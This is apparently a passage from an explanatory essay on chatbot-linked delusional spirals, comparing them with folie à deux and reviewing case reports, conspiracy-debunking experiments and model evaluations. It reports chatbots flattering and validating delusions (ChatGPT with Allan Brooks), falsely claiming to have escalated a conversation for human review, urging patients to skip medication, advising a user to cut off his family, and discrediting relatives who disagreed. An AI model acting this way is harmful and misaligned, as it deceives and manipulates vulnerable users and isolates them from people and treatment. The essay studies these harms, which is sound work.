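A cleaner test would separate a secondary from the inducer and give no medication. Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005) came close to this in *Folie à deux*, a report from Kozhikode, India. A 20-year-old man shared his mother's belief that the neighbours were trying to kill them with witchcraft. Doctors put the two in separate closed wards and kept the son off medication for nearly a week to find out whether his mother had imposed the delusion on him. His condition worsened, so they gave him two antipsychotics, and he recovered fully within a month.

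The son did not show the quick recovery that should follow separation in the imposed form, though a week is a short trial for a belief that had lasted four years, and being locked in a ward may itself have distressed him. Suresh Kumar and colleagues still classified the case as imposed, because the mother was dominant and had started the delusion. When the son left hospital, he agreed to live with an uncle, and both patients stayed well through ten months of follow-up.

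Other secondaries improved quickly. Sharon cites a woman who had adopted her husband's delusions, which were caused by Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. She got better soon after she and her husband were separated. *Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026) describes a case from Hungary in which a 38-year-old man had stopped eating solid food because of a delusion he shared with his mother. Within days of their separation, he was eating it again and the delusion was subsiding. He was also taking the antipsychotic haloperidol and had a history of schizophrenia, so his case is weaker evidence for the effect of separation than his quick recovery suggests.

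Separation may be unnecessary if the person who passed on the belief stops expressing it. *Folie a deux. On the subject of a case identified during confinement* (Alvarado Dafonte, Soldado Rodriguez and Coca Cruz, 2021) describes a Spanish woman who believed that her neighbours were watching her family and meant them harm. Her husband and two of their children believed it too. Doctors gave the woman paliperidone, and the whole household recovered. The report is very short and mentions neither a separation nor any treatment for the others. If it is complete, her relatives recovered after she was treated, without being separated from her or treated themselves. A developer might get a similar result by changing how a chatbot responds, without taking it away.

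Other secondaries remained ill even with both separation and medication. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes a mother and daughter in Geneva who had spent ten years in almost complete seclusion after the father's death. The hospital placed them on different wards. The mother, who was the inducer, lost her delusions within a few weeks, but the daughter recovered only partly. This fits the communicated form, in which the secondary keeps the belief. Staff noticed that the daughter revived her mother's delusions when she visited, so they strictly limited the visits. The mother had started the delusion, but by then each was reinforcing the other.

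### What else changes when people separate

Nearly all of these patients gained more than distance from the other person. A psychiatric ward also provides regular meals, a chance to sleep, medication and staff who do not share the delusion. Any of these could explain a patient's improvement, and several probably act together. The same is true of a chatbot user who stops using it because a worried sister has moved in, and who starts sleeping again and sees a doctor within the same week.

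Contact with new people probably matters less here than it seems to, because the people a patient meets do not always provide an outside check. The case report *Folie À Trois* describes a psychiatric inpatient whose delusion spread to her sister and to another patient on the unit. Delusions rarely spread this way. Suresh Kumar and colleagues point out that many people with schizophrenia live closely with relatives who never adopt their delusions.

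Separation can also do harm. Schopfer and Eshmawey found separation helpful for their own patients, but they cite an earlier report that it may increase the risk of bad outcomes. Separating someone from their only companion leaves them without company. Vasan's comparison with bereavement suggests that some chatbot users face a similar loss.

Nobody has established the best treatment for folie à deux. *Folie a deux / induced delusional disorder* (Lourenço, Falcão and colleagues, 2023) notes that the evidence consists of case reports and calls for studies that follow patients forward in time. Doctors are also more likely to write up a striking recovery than an ordinary failure, so published cases may make separation look more effective than it is. The cases are good evidence that separation sometimes helps a great deal, but they cannot show how often it does or whether it is enough on its own.

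### Which partner does the user resemble?

The comparison with chatbots also depends on whether the chatbot or the user is the inducer. If the chatbot is the inducer and the user is the secondary, the user's belief should fade once the chatbot is gone. But a chatbot has no fixed delusion to pass on when a conversation begins. Often the user is the inducer, bringing a suspicion or a grand idea that the chatbot goes along with as a passive secondary would.

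Inducers have less to gain from separation, because their delusion did not come from the other person. In several of the cases, they recovered more slowly. The twin with schizophrenia improved gradually while her sister improved within two days, and Andrea and colleagues report that the Hungarian mother took longer to recover than her son. After a month of treatment, the mother in Kozhikode was only partly better, while her son had recovered fully. In Geneva, however, the mother did better than her daughter. If most chatbot users resemble inducers, taking the chatbot away might stop the belief from growing but leave users still largely certain of it.

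Many users do not clearly fit either role. Some start with a practical task and first encounter the extraordinary claim in a chatbot's reply, for instance that it is conscious. The chat-log estimates, in which user and chatbot influence each other, also suggest a mixture. Human pairs can be just as hard to classify. Bhutani and Huremovic saw a 47-year-old hospital patient and her mother who both feared that someone was listening in on them. During one interview the two women alternated in taking the lead, and the doctors could not tell who had started the delusion.

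The two situations also differ in duration. In Arnone and colleagues' review, the secondaries had been exposed to the inducer's psychosis for about six years on average, while many chatbot spirals last weeks or months. A newer belief may be easier to lose, which would make separation more effective for chatbot users than for secondaries. But separation from a chatbot is harder to enforce. A hospital can put two sisters in different units, but a patient who keeps a phone can still use the chatbot. Even a user who never sends another message can reread saved conversations for reassurance.

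### Patients who stopped using a chatbot

Clinicians have begun to publish cases in which a patient stopped using a chatbot or used it much less. The best-known case is the 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her delusions resolved completely after seven days in hospital. At home she started using ChatGPT again, named it Alfred, and asked it for a form of therapy. Three months later she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered again after another three days in hospital.

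The delusion went away when she stopped using the chatbot and came back after she resumed. This looks like good evidence that separation helped, but Pierre and colleagues record that other things changed at the same times.

| | During the first hospital stay | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No use reported | Extensive use resumed |
| Antipsychotic medication | Started | Stopped |
| Stimulant for attention deficit disorder | Withheld | Restarted |
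| Sleep | Sedative available at night | Little sleep because of air travel |

All four changes could have helped her in hospital and harmed her afterwards, so we can't tell from her case which of them mattered. The chatbot's replies also don't explain the relapse well. By then ChatGPT had switched her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement, and they take this as support for the possibility that a chatbot's role is sometimes more coincidental than causal. When she left hospital the second time, she planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

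A British case involved a more deliberate separation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, which treated his state as a spiritual awakening. Doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, but he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. The hospital then detained him under mental health law. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and ward staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan.

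Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal, his grand ideas weakened and he began to see that he had been ill. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he was at first mildly manic again. He stopped taking olanzapine there but continued to improve, so medication cannot explain the whole recovery. Separation from the chatbot might explain part of it, but he had also stopped taking psychedelics and was attending group therapy. Shah and Morrin consider the psychedelics the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

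The clinicians in the third case borrowed directly from the treatment of shared delusions. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks of paliperidone tablets had helped him little. A peer-support worker found that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

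The team and the patient agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and limit its use to short supervised tasks rather than ban it outright. He also joined an in-person group for people with social anxiety, which was meant to replace the chatbot as his main source of support. At the same time, he switched from tablets to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take his medication. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his condition closely followed how reliably he received the injections. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the combined treatment, and the medication in particular, than for separation alone.

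In both of these cases the chatbot had also undermined treatment by advising the patient against his medication. Separation can help even if it doesn't directly weaken the belief, because the patient stops getting advice that contradicts his doctors. On this account, separation and human contact are compatible, since other people can get through to the patient more easily once he is no longer using the chatbot.

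### Who brings the separation about

The British case also shows that relatives can intervene without first persuading the person. The man later wrote that he had ignored all advice from his family, friends and doctors while he was attached to the chatbot. His partner and a friend still got him to the emergency department, and his family limited his access to the laptop.

Relatives rarely have this much power. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that the ban restricted the man's right to receive information, but argue that it was justified because he was too ill to make his own decisions about the chatbot. Most adults in a delusional spiral are not in hospital and can legally decide for themselves. A husband can ask his wife to stop using a chatbot, but he cannot make her, and she is unlikely to agree while she believes it is conscious and needs her help.

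The stories of James and other members of the Human Line Project suggest that people who never went to hospital often stopped using the chatbot because they had begun to doubt it, instead of doubting it because they had stopped. Someone who no longer believes that a chatbot is alive has less reason to go on talking to it. So even if former users who stay away relapse less often than those who return, this would not prove that staying away protects them, because they may have been less convinced to begin with.

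Retiring a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, avoids this problem because the company decides when the conversations end, regardless of users' doubts. It also takes the model away from everyone at once, without adding a doctor, a drug or a support group. Measuring users' certainty before and after the retirement date would test separation more cleanly than any of the hospital cases. The main difficulty is that many users would carry on with the next model, as the woman in Pierre and colleagues' report did with GPT-5.

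## The view that disagreement works whoever voices it

On this view, a chatbot's disagreement can break a belief feedback loop just as a friend's can. Someone who loses one chatbot will often turn to another, and the new one may disagree with them. The disagreement must be independent, meaning that the user's earlier conversations have not shaped it, and must give the user a reason to reconsider. A relative, a fact-check or a second chatbot could each meet these conditions.

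If the view is right, a good argument should weaken a false belief about equally whether people think it comes from a human or a machine. Chatbots would also have to disagree reliably when a user brings them a delusion. Experiments on conspiracy theories mostly support the claim about arguments, but many chatbots go along with delusional users.

### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

Allan Brooks, who now helps run the Human Line Project's support group, ended his spiral by using one chatbot to challenge another. In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) traces the spiral to 6 May 2025, when Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. He said mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this insightful, and within 36 messages it told him he had "pierced the veil".

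Over the following days the chatbot, which Brooks named Lawrence, helped him develop "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. The chatbot claimed the theory could break modern encryption and urged him to warn the authorities. Brooks had not finished high school and could not judge the code it had him run. At the height of the episode, he spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and barely ate.

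Brooks had doubts from the first conversation, when he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional and it answered "Not even remotely crazy". He asked repeatedly over the following weeks and got the same reassurance. The transcripts run to more than a million words, according to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%.

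Brooks also heard from several sources outside ChatGPT.

| Outside source | Response | Effect on Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Four old friends | Curiosity and enthusiasm | Felt encouraged |
| Security agencies and cryptographers | Silence, except for one expert who sent test puzzles and then stopped replying | Began to fear surveillance |
| Google's chatbot Gemini | Said he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable | Remained uncertain |
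| His older brother | Told him to snap out of it | Played the theory down in front of his brother |
| Astronomers, whom he told about a message from aliens | Silence | Grew more doubtful |
| Gemini again, on 24 May | Put the odds of such a discovery at "approaching 0%" | Panicked, then gave up the belief |

Before asking Gemini the second time, Brooks realised that his earlier prompts had been leading. He opened a new chat and asked how likely a framework like his was to be wrong if a hypothetical person had built it with ChatGPT. Gemini replied that the other AI was probably mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks took this reply back to ChatGPT, which defended the theory, and he relayed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour. ChatGPT eventually apologised and admitted that none of it was real.

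### Why Gemini's second answer worked

The people around Brooks did not reliably disagree with him. His friends were enthusiastic, probably because they could not judge the mathematics any better than he could. His brother did disagree, but in Milton's account he offered a diagnosis rather than an argument against the theory. ChatGPT then explained away the brother's reaction, telling Brooks that not everyone was ready for what he had found.

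Being ignored could support Brooks's belief or weaken it. When the security agencies ignored him, he could believe that they were watching him, and ChatGPT told him that surveillance was probable. The astronomers' silence was harder to explain. Brooks could understand a famous scientist ignoring him, but he had also told dozens of junior researchers that he had a message from aliens, and none of them had replied. People who never argued with him therefore helped to weaken the belief, because they did not react as they would have if it were true.

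Gemini gave Brooks both a flattering answer and a crushing one, so the identity of the speaker cannot explain the difference. The New York Times reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, in a passage quoted by Longreads, attribute the break to the fact that Gemini received the whole fantastic scenario in one message, while ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece. This fits the finding by Mehta and colleagues that a chatbot's earlier endorsements make further ones more likely. But the theory was presumably just as new to Gemini when Brooks first asked about it, so the neutral wording of his second question probably mattered at least as much.

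A new chat with ChatGPT would have been a weaker check, because an update in April 2025 let it draw on a user's earlier conversations. The case is good evidence that a machine can make the decisive argument, but weaker evidence that it can do so alone, since Brooks asked a fair question only after the researchers' silence had made him doubt.

### Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy theories show how a chatbot's disagreement can affect a larger group of people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too shallow and too general. Committed believers often know far more of the supposed evidence than the sceptics who argue with them, but a language model can answer whatever evidence a particular believer brings up.

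The researchers asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change their minds, then argued against those reasons. According to the study's data page, belief fell by about 20% among 2,044 believers, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that a fact-check of a sample of the AI's arguments found 99% of them true.

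In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why the dialogues work by removing their features one at a time. In two experiments, 2,193 people rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at an average of about 81.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
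| 1 | Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI gives replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue, with a newer model | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message and no dialogue | 11.8 |
| 2 | Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The AI did not need to seem neutral or friendly, and a single message had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. However, the first experiment could not detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so the framing may still matter somewhat.

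The second experiment also asked participants whether friends and relatives had told them they agreed with the theory. Even among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue reduced belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. Outside disagreement can therefore have some effect on people whose friends and relatives share the belief. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a similar success in a study of 1,224 Americans using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on beliefs closely tied to people's identity.

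The dialogues weakened belief in the theory by a large amount for a single conversation, but most participants still believed it afterwards. In the second experiment, 23.1% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. The two-month result from 2024 is the main evidence that the change lasts, because *Just the Facts* measured belief only immediately after the conversation.

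### When the speaker seems human

Costello and colleagues conclude that people might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested part of this idea with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025). GPT-4o argued against a false belief in every conversation, but the researchers told some participants it was an AI and others it was an expert. The label made no significant difference. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience.

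The researchers never said that the expert was human. Only 45% of the participants in that group clearly described the speaker as a person, and another 21% suspected an AI. The result did not change when the researchers excluded participants who had seen through the deception, but the study is still a fairly weak test of the effect of a human label.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a stronger label and got a different result. Their participants discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew it was an AI and about 13 among those who thought it was human. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral,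 which may explain the difference.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people may have been harder to persuade in general, in which case excluding them would make the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded participants began with similar levels of belief, so this probably does not explain the whole gap. The team suggests that people have grown warier of AI and are especially wary of it on health questions.

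These results do not show a consistent advantage for either kind of speaker. In the experiment on judging faces, participants accepted corrections more readily when they thought an AI had made them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are less easily persuaded by a chatbot they regard as politically biased. In the debunking experiments, though, the argument still had an effect however the speaker was labelled, which supports the view that disagreement works whoever seems to voice it.

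These experiments don't show that a real friend would do as well, because an AI wrote every argument in them. A friend who says "that can't be right" is human but may not know the facts. A friend who knew enough cryptography to find the mistake might have helped Brooks as much as Gemini did.

### When the chatbot corrects itself

Disagreement could also come from the chatbot that spread the false belief. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Drew also told them something false about health, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Then Drew, a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page corrected the claim. Participants rated their belief in the claim and their trust in Drew on seven-point scales.

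| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Trust in Drew afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry, the "expert" chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

The drops in belief did not differ significantly, which again suggests that the content of a correction matters more than its source. But the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences, and no human delivered a correction. Participants had also heard the false claim about spinach only minutes earlier and had little reason to care whether it was true, whereas someone who has spent weeks on a theory of everything has much more to lose by giving it up.

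Drew kept more of the users' trust when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee see this as an advantage, which it is for a minor factual error. But after a delusional spiral, continued trust in the chatbot could be harmful. When ChatGPT finally admitted its errors to Brooks, it also told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Adler found that ChatGPT could not do this. A correction from another source may be safer for a user like Brooks because it also makes the original chatbot less credible.

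### When the second chatbot agrees

A user who seeks a second opinion from a chatbot may find another source of agreement. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how five models respond to a delusional user. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave each model test messages in which Lee asked, for example, about stopping his medication or cutting off his family. These messages followed either none of the earlier conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it.

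| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The replies without any earlier conversation come closest to asking a second chatbot. Even in these, Grok scored 1.65 for risk. When Lee said he wanted to leave his family for "the mission", it advised him to block their messages and change his phone number. Asking a chatbot that hasn't seen the earlier conversation is therefore not enough if it readily accepts what a user says. Three of the five models were in the high-risk group, so a user who tries several chatbots has a good chance of finding one that agrees. One of the three was a later version of Gemini, the chatbot that had helped Brooks.

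A long conversation history made some models less safe and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns, when it also claimed to be conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies as the history grew, apparently because they treated it as a sign that Lee was unwell. Another model had written the earlier replies, but these two had no way to tell and sometimes took responsibility for them. Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply to most prompts, but the gap between the two groups is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

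### Whether newer models do better

*DelusionEval* used chat histories from real spirals rather than an invented conversation. Each model wrote a new reply to every user message in 589 stretches of chat, usually about 20 messages long. In the original chats, 86.2% of the replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion. GPT-4o did so in 50.3% of its new replies, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. The original figure is high partly because the team deliberately chose harmful conversations.

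Newer models were not always better. Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about 4 percentage points. A longer history made delusional replies more common for GPT-5.4, which seems to conflict with the improvement that Nicholls and colleagues saw in GPT-5.2. Lee's conversation escalated steadily into an obvious crisis, whereas real histories may give a model fewer clear warnings.

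Models may fail in these ways partly because they treat a delusion as fiction. In *DelusionEval*, a Qwen model's visible reasoning often described its replies as role-play or creative writing. The user may not see the conversation that way. Mehta and colleagues note that some real spirals seem to have begun as role-play and gradually become sincere belief.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between models. In simulated conversations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns. Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download and run, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models did so in 53–61%. Instructing models to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce these rates, but instructing them to look for delusions, combined with guidance on how to respond, did.

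A chatbot can recognise a delusion without giving useful advice. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user developing psychosis. Three Claude 4.5 models began to describe the problem in clinical terms between the third and sixth days, and soon advised the user to step away from the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Instant began to use clinical terms on the seventh day but never gave that advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models never recognised the problem. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days mean little.

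All these figures may differ from what users see, because most researchers test models through the programming interface (API), while ordinary users talk to a product with extra instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI playing the user. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as it did in the ChatGPT product. In the product, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user nearly once per turn.

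Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In August 2025, GPT-5 accessed through the API showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. The best recent models are much more likely to challenge a delusion than GPT-4o was, but a user cannot assume that any particular chatbot will. Developers have since released models that none of these tests covered.

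### Survey volunteers and people with delusions

The debunking experiments recruited ordinary adults who found a conspiracy theory convincing, and they differ from people with delusions. The average participant became less certain after a few minutes of counter-evidence, whereas someone with a delusion would have stayed convinced. The experiments also did not select people who were manic, going without sleep or afraid for their lives, as some users in spirals are. Aquilina and colleagues note that psychiatrists question a delusion only cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may become defensive and stop trusting them.

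The beliefs also matter less to the people who hold them. Ballot and colleagues point out that the most common topic in the 2024 study was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which few people today would organise their lives around. When the AI used evidence in the first *Just the Facts* experiment, belief fell by about 8 points among participants who called their theory very important to them. This is encouraging, but believing a theory about a president, even an important one, is different from believing that one has been chosen to save the world.

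Conspiracy theories are also public. Thousands of people have argued over the Kennedy assassination, and a language model can draw on decades of their rebuttals. A chatbot spiral is usually private, as the title of *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests. Nobody had written a rebuttal of chronoarithmics, but Gemini could answer Brooks because his theory made claims about encryption that conflict with established knowledge. A second chatbot has much less to check when a user feels a dead relative's presence in the first one's replies.

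Finally, participants in the experiments heard the AI's case against their belief without another chatbot answering it. Brooks took Gemini's arguments back to ChatGPT, which at first had a reply to each one. He kept going until the replies stopped convincing him, but a less doubtful user could have stopped after ChatGPT's first defence. None of the debunking experiments tested how much of the effect would last if participants could return to a chatbot that still agreed with them.

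## The view that other people often cannot get through

Many people in delusional spirals have a partner, parents or close friends, and the belief grows anyway. By the time family or friends speak up, the user may have stopped trusting them or may already have an explanation for their doubts, so that another objection changes nothing. Mehta and colleagues write more generally that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, though it seems the obvious response.

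Contact with other people can fail to break a spiral in two ways that look alike from outside. Some users hide the belief, as James did, so their relatives never get to test it. Others share it, hear the objections and reject them. Only the second kind of case is evidence against the view that other people supply the missing check, and reports of spirals often leave out whether anyone objected.

### Michael and Dex

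404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes two friends under the pseudonyms David and Michael. Michael had asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project, and David offered to look at it. None of the code made sense to David, and the parts that ran did nothing. Michael then sent him thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations that alternated between more broken code and musings on spirituality and quantum physics. Michael believed he and ChatGPT had discovered a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics.

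David was about as well placed to help as a friend can be. He could read the code, while Allan Brooks's friends had been unable to judge Brooks's mathematics. He and Michael had often talked deeply about religion and how people perceive the world, and Michael had asked for his opinion. They discussed how anyone could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying. Michael still spoke of his discovery as if it were obvious, and David felt he was talking to a cult member.

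Michael's case counts against the idea that a knowledgeable friend could do as much as Gemini did for Brooks. However, it is one friend's account, and doubts can take time to have an effect. Brooks also dismissed his brother's reaction, then gave up his theory after further disappointments.

Dex, as he is known in the Human Line Project support group he co-founded, lost his marriage after his wife said she had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT in spring 2025, according to NPR. He first hoped that other members' experiences would show him how to reconnect with her, but he has given up that hope and now supports people in his position.

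Former users have told the group's families that a spiral makes them feel important and "intimately heard". Dex finds this hard to face because he wonders whether he failed to give his wife that feeling. The former users' accounts also suggest why a spouse's objections can fail even when they are correct. Giving up the belief may mean giving up an attentive listener, which a good argument does not replace. But NPR tells only Dex's side of the story, and a marriage can end for several reasons.

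### What 185 reports contain

The Human Line Project has collected many more such accounts through a form on its website. Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues at King's College London analysed the responses from August 2025 to February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from users and 90 from people who knew a user. The second group included 40 parents, siblings or children, 27 partners and 8 friends.

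Pairs of clinicians read each account and recorded whether it clearly described a delusion, a loss of insight (the user no longer recognising that something was wrong) and various consequences.

| Clearly described in the account | Users (95) | Relatives, friends and others (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 40.5% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
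| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 33.0% |
| Symptoms continuing | 6.3% | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Recovery | 8.4% | 0% | 4.3% |

The accounts from relatives and friends support the sceptical view best. Each of these 90 users had at least one person worried enough to fill in a form about them. Knowing someone who cares is evidently not enough protection, since the clinicians found no clear recovery among these users, and in 24 cases the symptoms were continuing.

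These accounts are much weaker evidence that pushback fails. The form that relatives filled in had no question about whether anyone had challenged the belief or how the user had reacted. The accounts are also likely to miss people whose relatives talked them out of a strange idea early, because those relatives have little harm to report. The figure for relationship breakdown does not show who ended the relationship or whether the belief was the reason.

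The clinicians found a clear recovery in 8 accounts (4.3%) and continuing symptoms in 30. Most of the others did not clearly describe either, so the figure does not mean that only 4.3% of users recovered. The clinicians also often disagreed about recovery. Their agreement was 0.35, compared with 0.52 for delusions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. And an estranged husband, for example, may not know that his wife has recovered. Morrin and colleagues treat their results as an early warning, not as an estimate of how common these outcomes are.

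### The gap in reported isolation

Relatives and friends reported isolation far more often than users did. The gap of 53.9 percentage points was the largest difference between the two groups. But the groups answered different questions about different cases, so the gap does not show that users in a spiral fail to notice how far they have withdrawn.

The form for relatives included a direct question about isolation, "Did they isolate themselves or stop engaging in real-world relationships?", and offered isolation as an option in a list of harms. The two forms also differed in that the relatives' version had no question about previous diagnoses. Morrin and colleagues counted only what an account clearly described, so a user who was isolated but did not mention it counted as not isolated. If the users' form covered isolation less directly, part of the gap came from the questionnaire itself.

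The wording cannot fully explain the difference, because relatives described a loss of insight 37.9 points more often than users did even though the relatives' form had no question about insight. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in an acute episode may not recognise or report their own delusions, and that relatives may report more severe or conspicuous cases.

The two groups of accounts probably describe different kinds of people. Users who reported on themselves had a median age of 30, compared with 38 for users described by others, and 13.7% had used the companion app Character.AI, compared with 2.2%. Researchers would need accounts of the same episode from both a user and a relative to find out how much the two disagree.

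A user and a relative could also disagree without either being wrong. Someone who spends ten hours a day in intense conversation with a chatbot may not feel alone, while their partner in the next room sees that they no longer come to dinner. The overall figure of 56.8% therefore depends heavily on how many relatives responded, and is not a reliable estimate of the share of users in spirals who become isolated.

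### Beliefs that stay hidden

Even people who live with a chatbot user may know nothing about the conversations. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Enya Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and strange behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

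Her parents had not seen these claims, so they could not have questioned them earlier. Doing so might not have prevented the episode. The girl also had a cold and a low fever, so doctors investigated physical causes, and no one can tell from the messages alone how much the chatbot contributed.

The parents of the 19-year-old man who called his chatbot Noah knew more. They helped him start his medication, but over the next six weeks they saw him become more secretive and avoidant. He told a peer-support worker that Noah was "the only person that understands me". Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that this worker had built an excellent relationship with him. A patient may tell someone outside the family things he does not tell his parents, so the parents' failure to get through does not mean that nobody can.

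Doctors can miss the same information. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. A psychiatrist who asks only about hours of use might conclude that the patient's chatbot use is a harmless hobby.

### Doubts that the user explains away

Once relatives know, the chatbot can give the user a reason to discount them. Etienne Brisson told The Logic that chatbots isolate people by convincing them of their genius or righteousness. He has kept screenshots of conversations his relative had with a chatbot called AlisS during 21 days on a psychiatric ward. AlisS expressed sympathy for the relative's grief and exhaustion, and told him that he had spoken the truth and that "they didn't hear you". It also offered to help him use his stay to write a book chapter about AI sentience.

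These messages could undermine the family and the doctors without insulting them, by implying that everyone who disagreed had failed to listen. Further disagreement could then only confirm that implication. Brisson compares such chatbots to cults, which also turn members against outsiders, though a chatbot may produce these replies just because they fit what the user has written.

A chatbot can also fail to direct the user to other people. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina and colleagues simulated pairs of conversations in which a user became increasingly distressed and finally spoke of self-harm or of hurting others. One conversation in each pair also included a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient. The six models tested directed the user to professional, medical or social support up to 4.5 times less often when the delusion was present, although they recognised the distress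 about equally well in both versions.

The failure depended strongly on the model, and the smaller downloadable models again performed worst. Because the users were invented, these conversations show what advice a model gives but not whether a real person would follow it and call a friend.

Some users remain loyal to the chatbot after they learn that its claims were false. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues told a chatbot that it might have lied without knowing it, and that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". A relative who proves the chatbot wrong may therefore not end the attachment. The user may even forgive the chatbot's mistakes more easily than the relative's.

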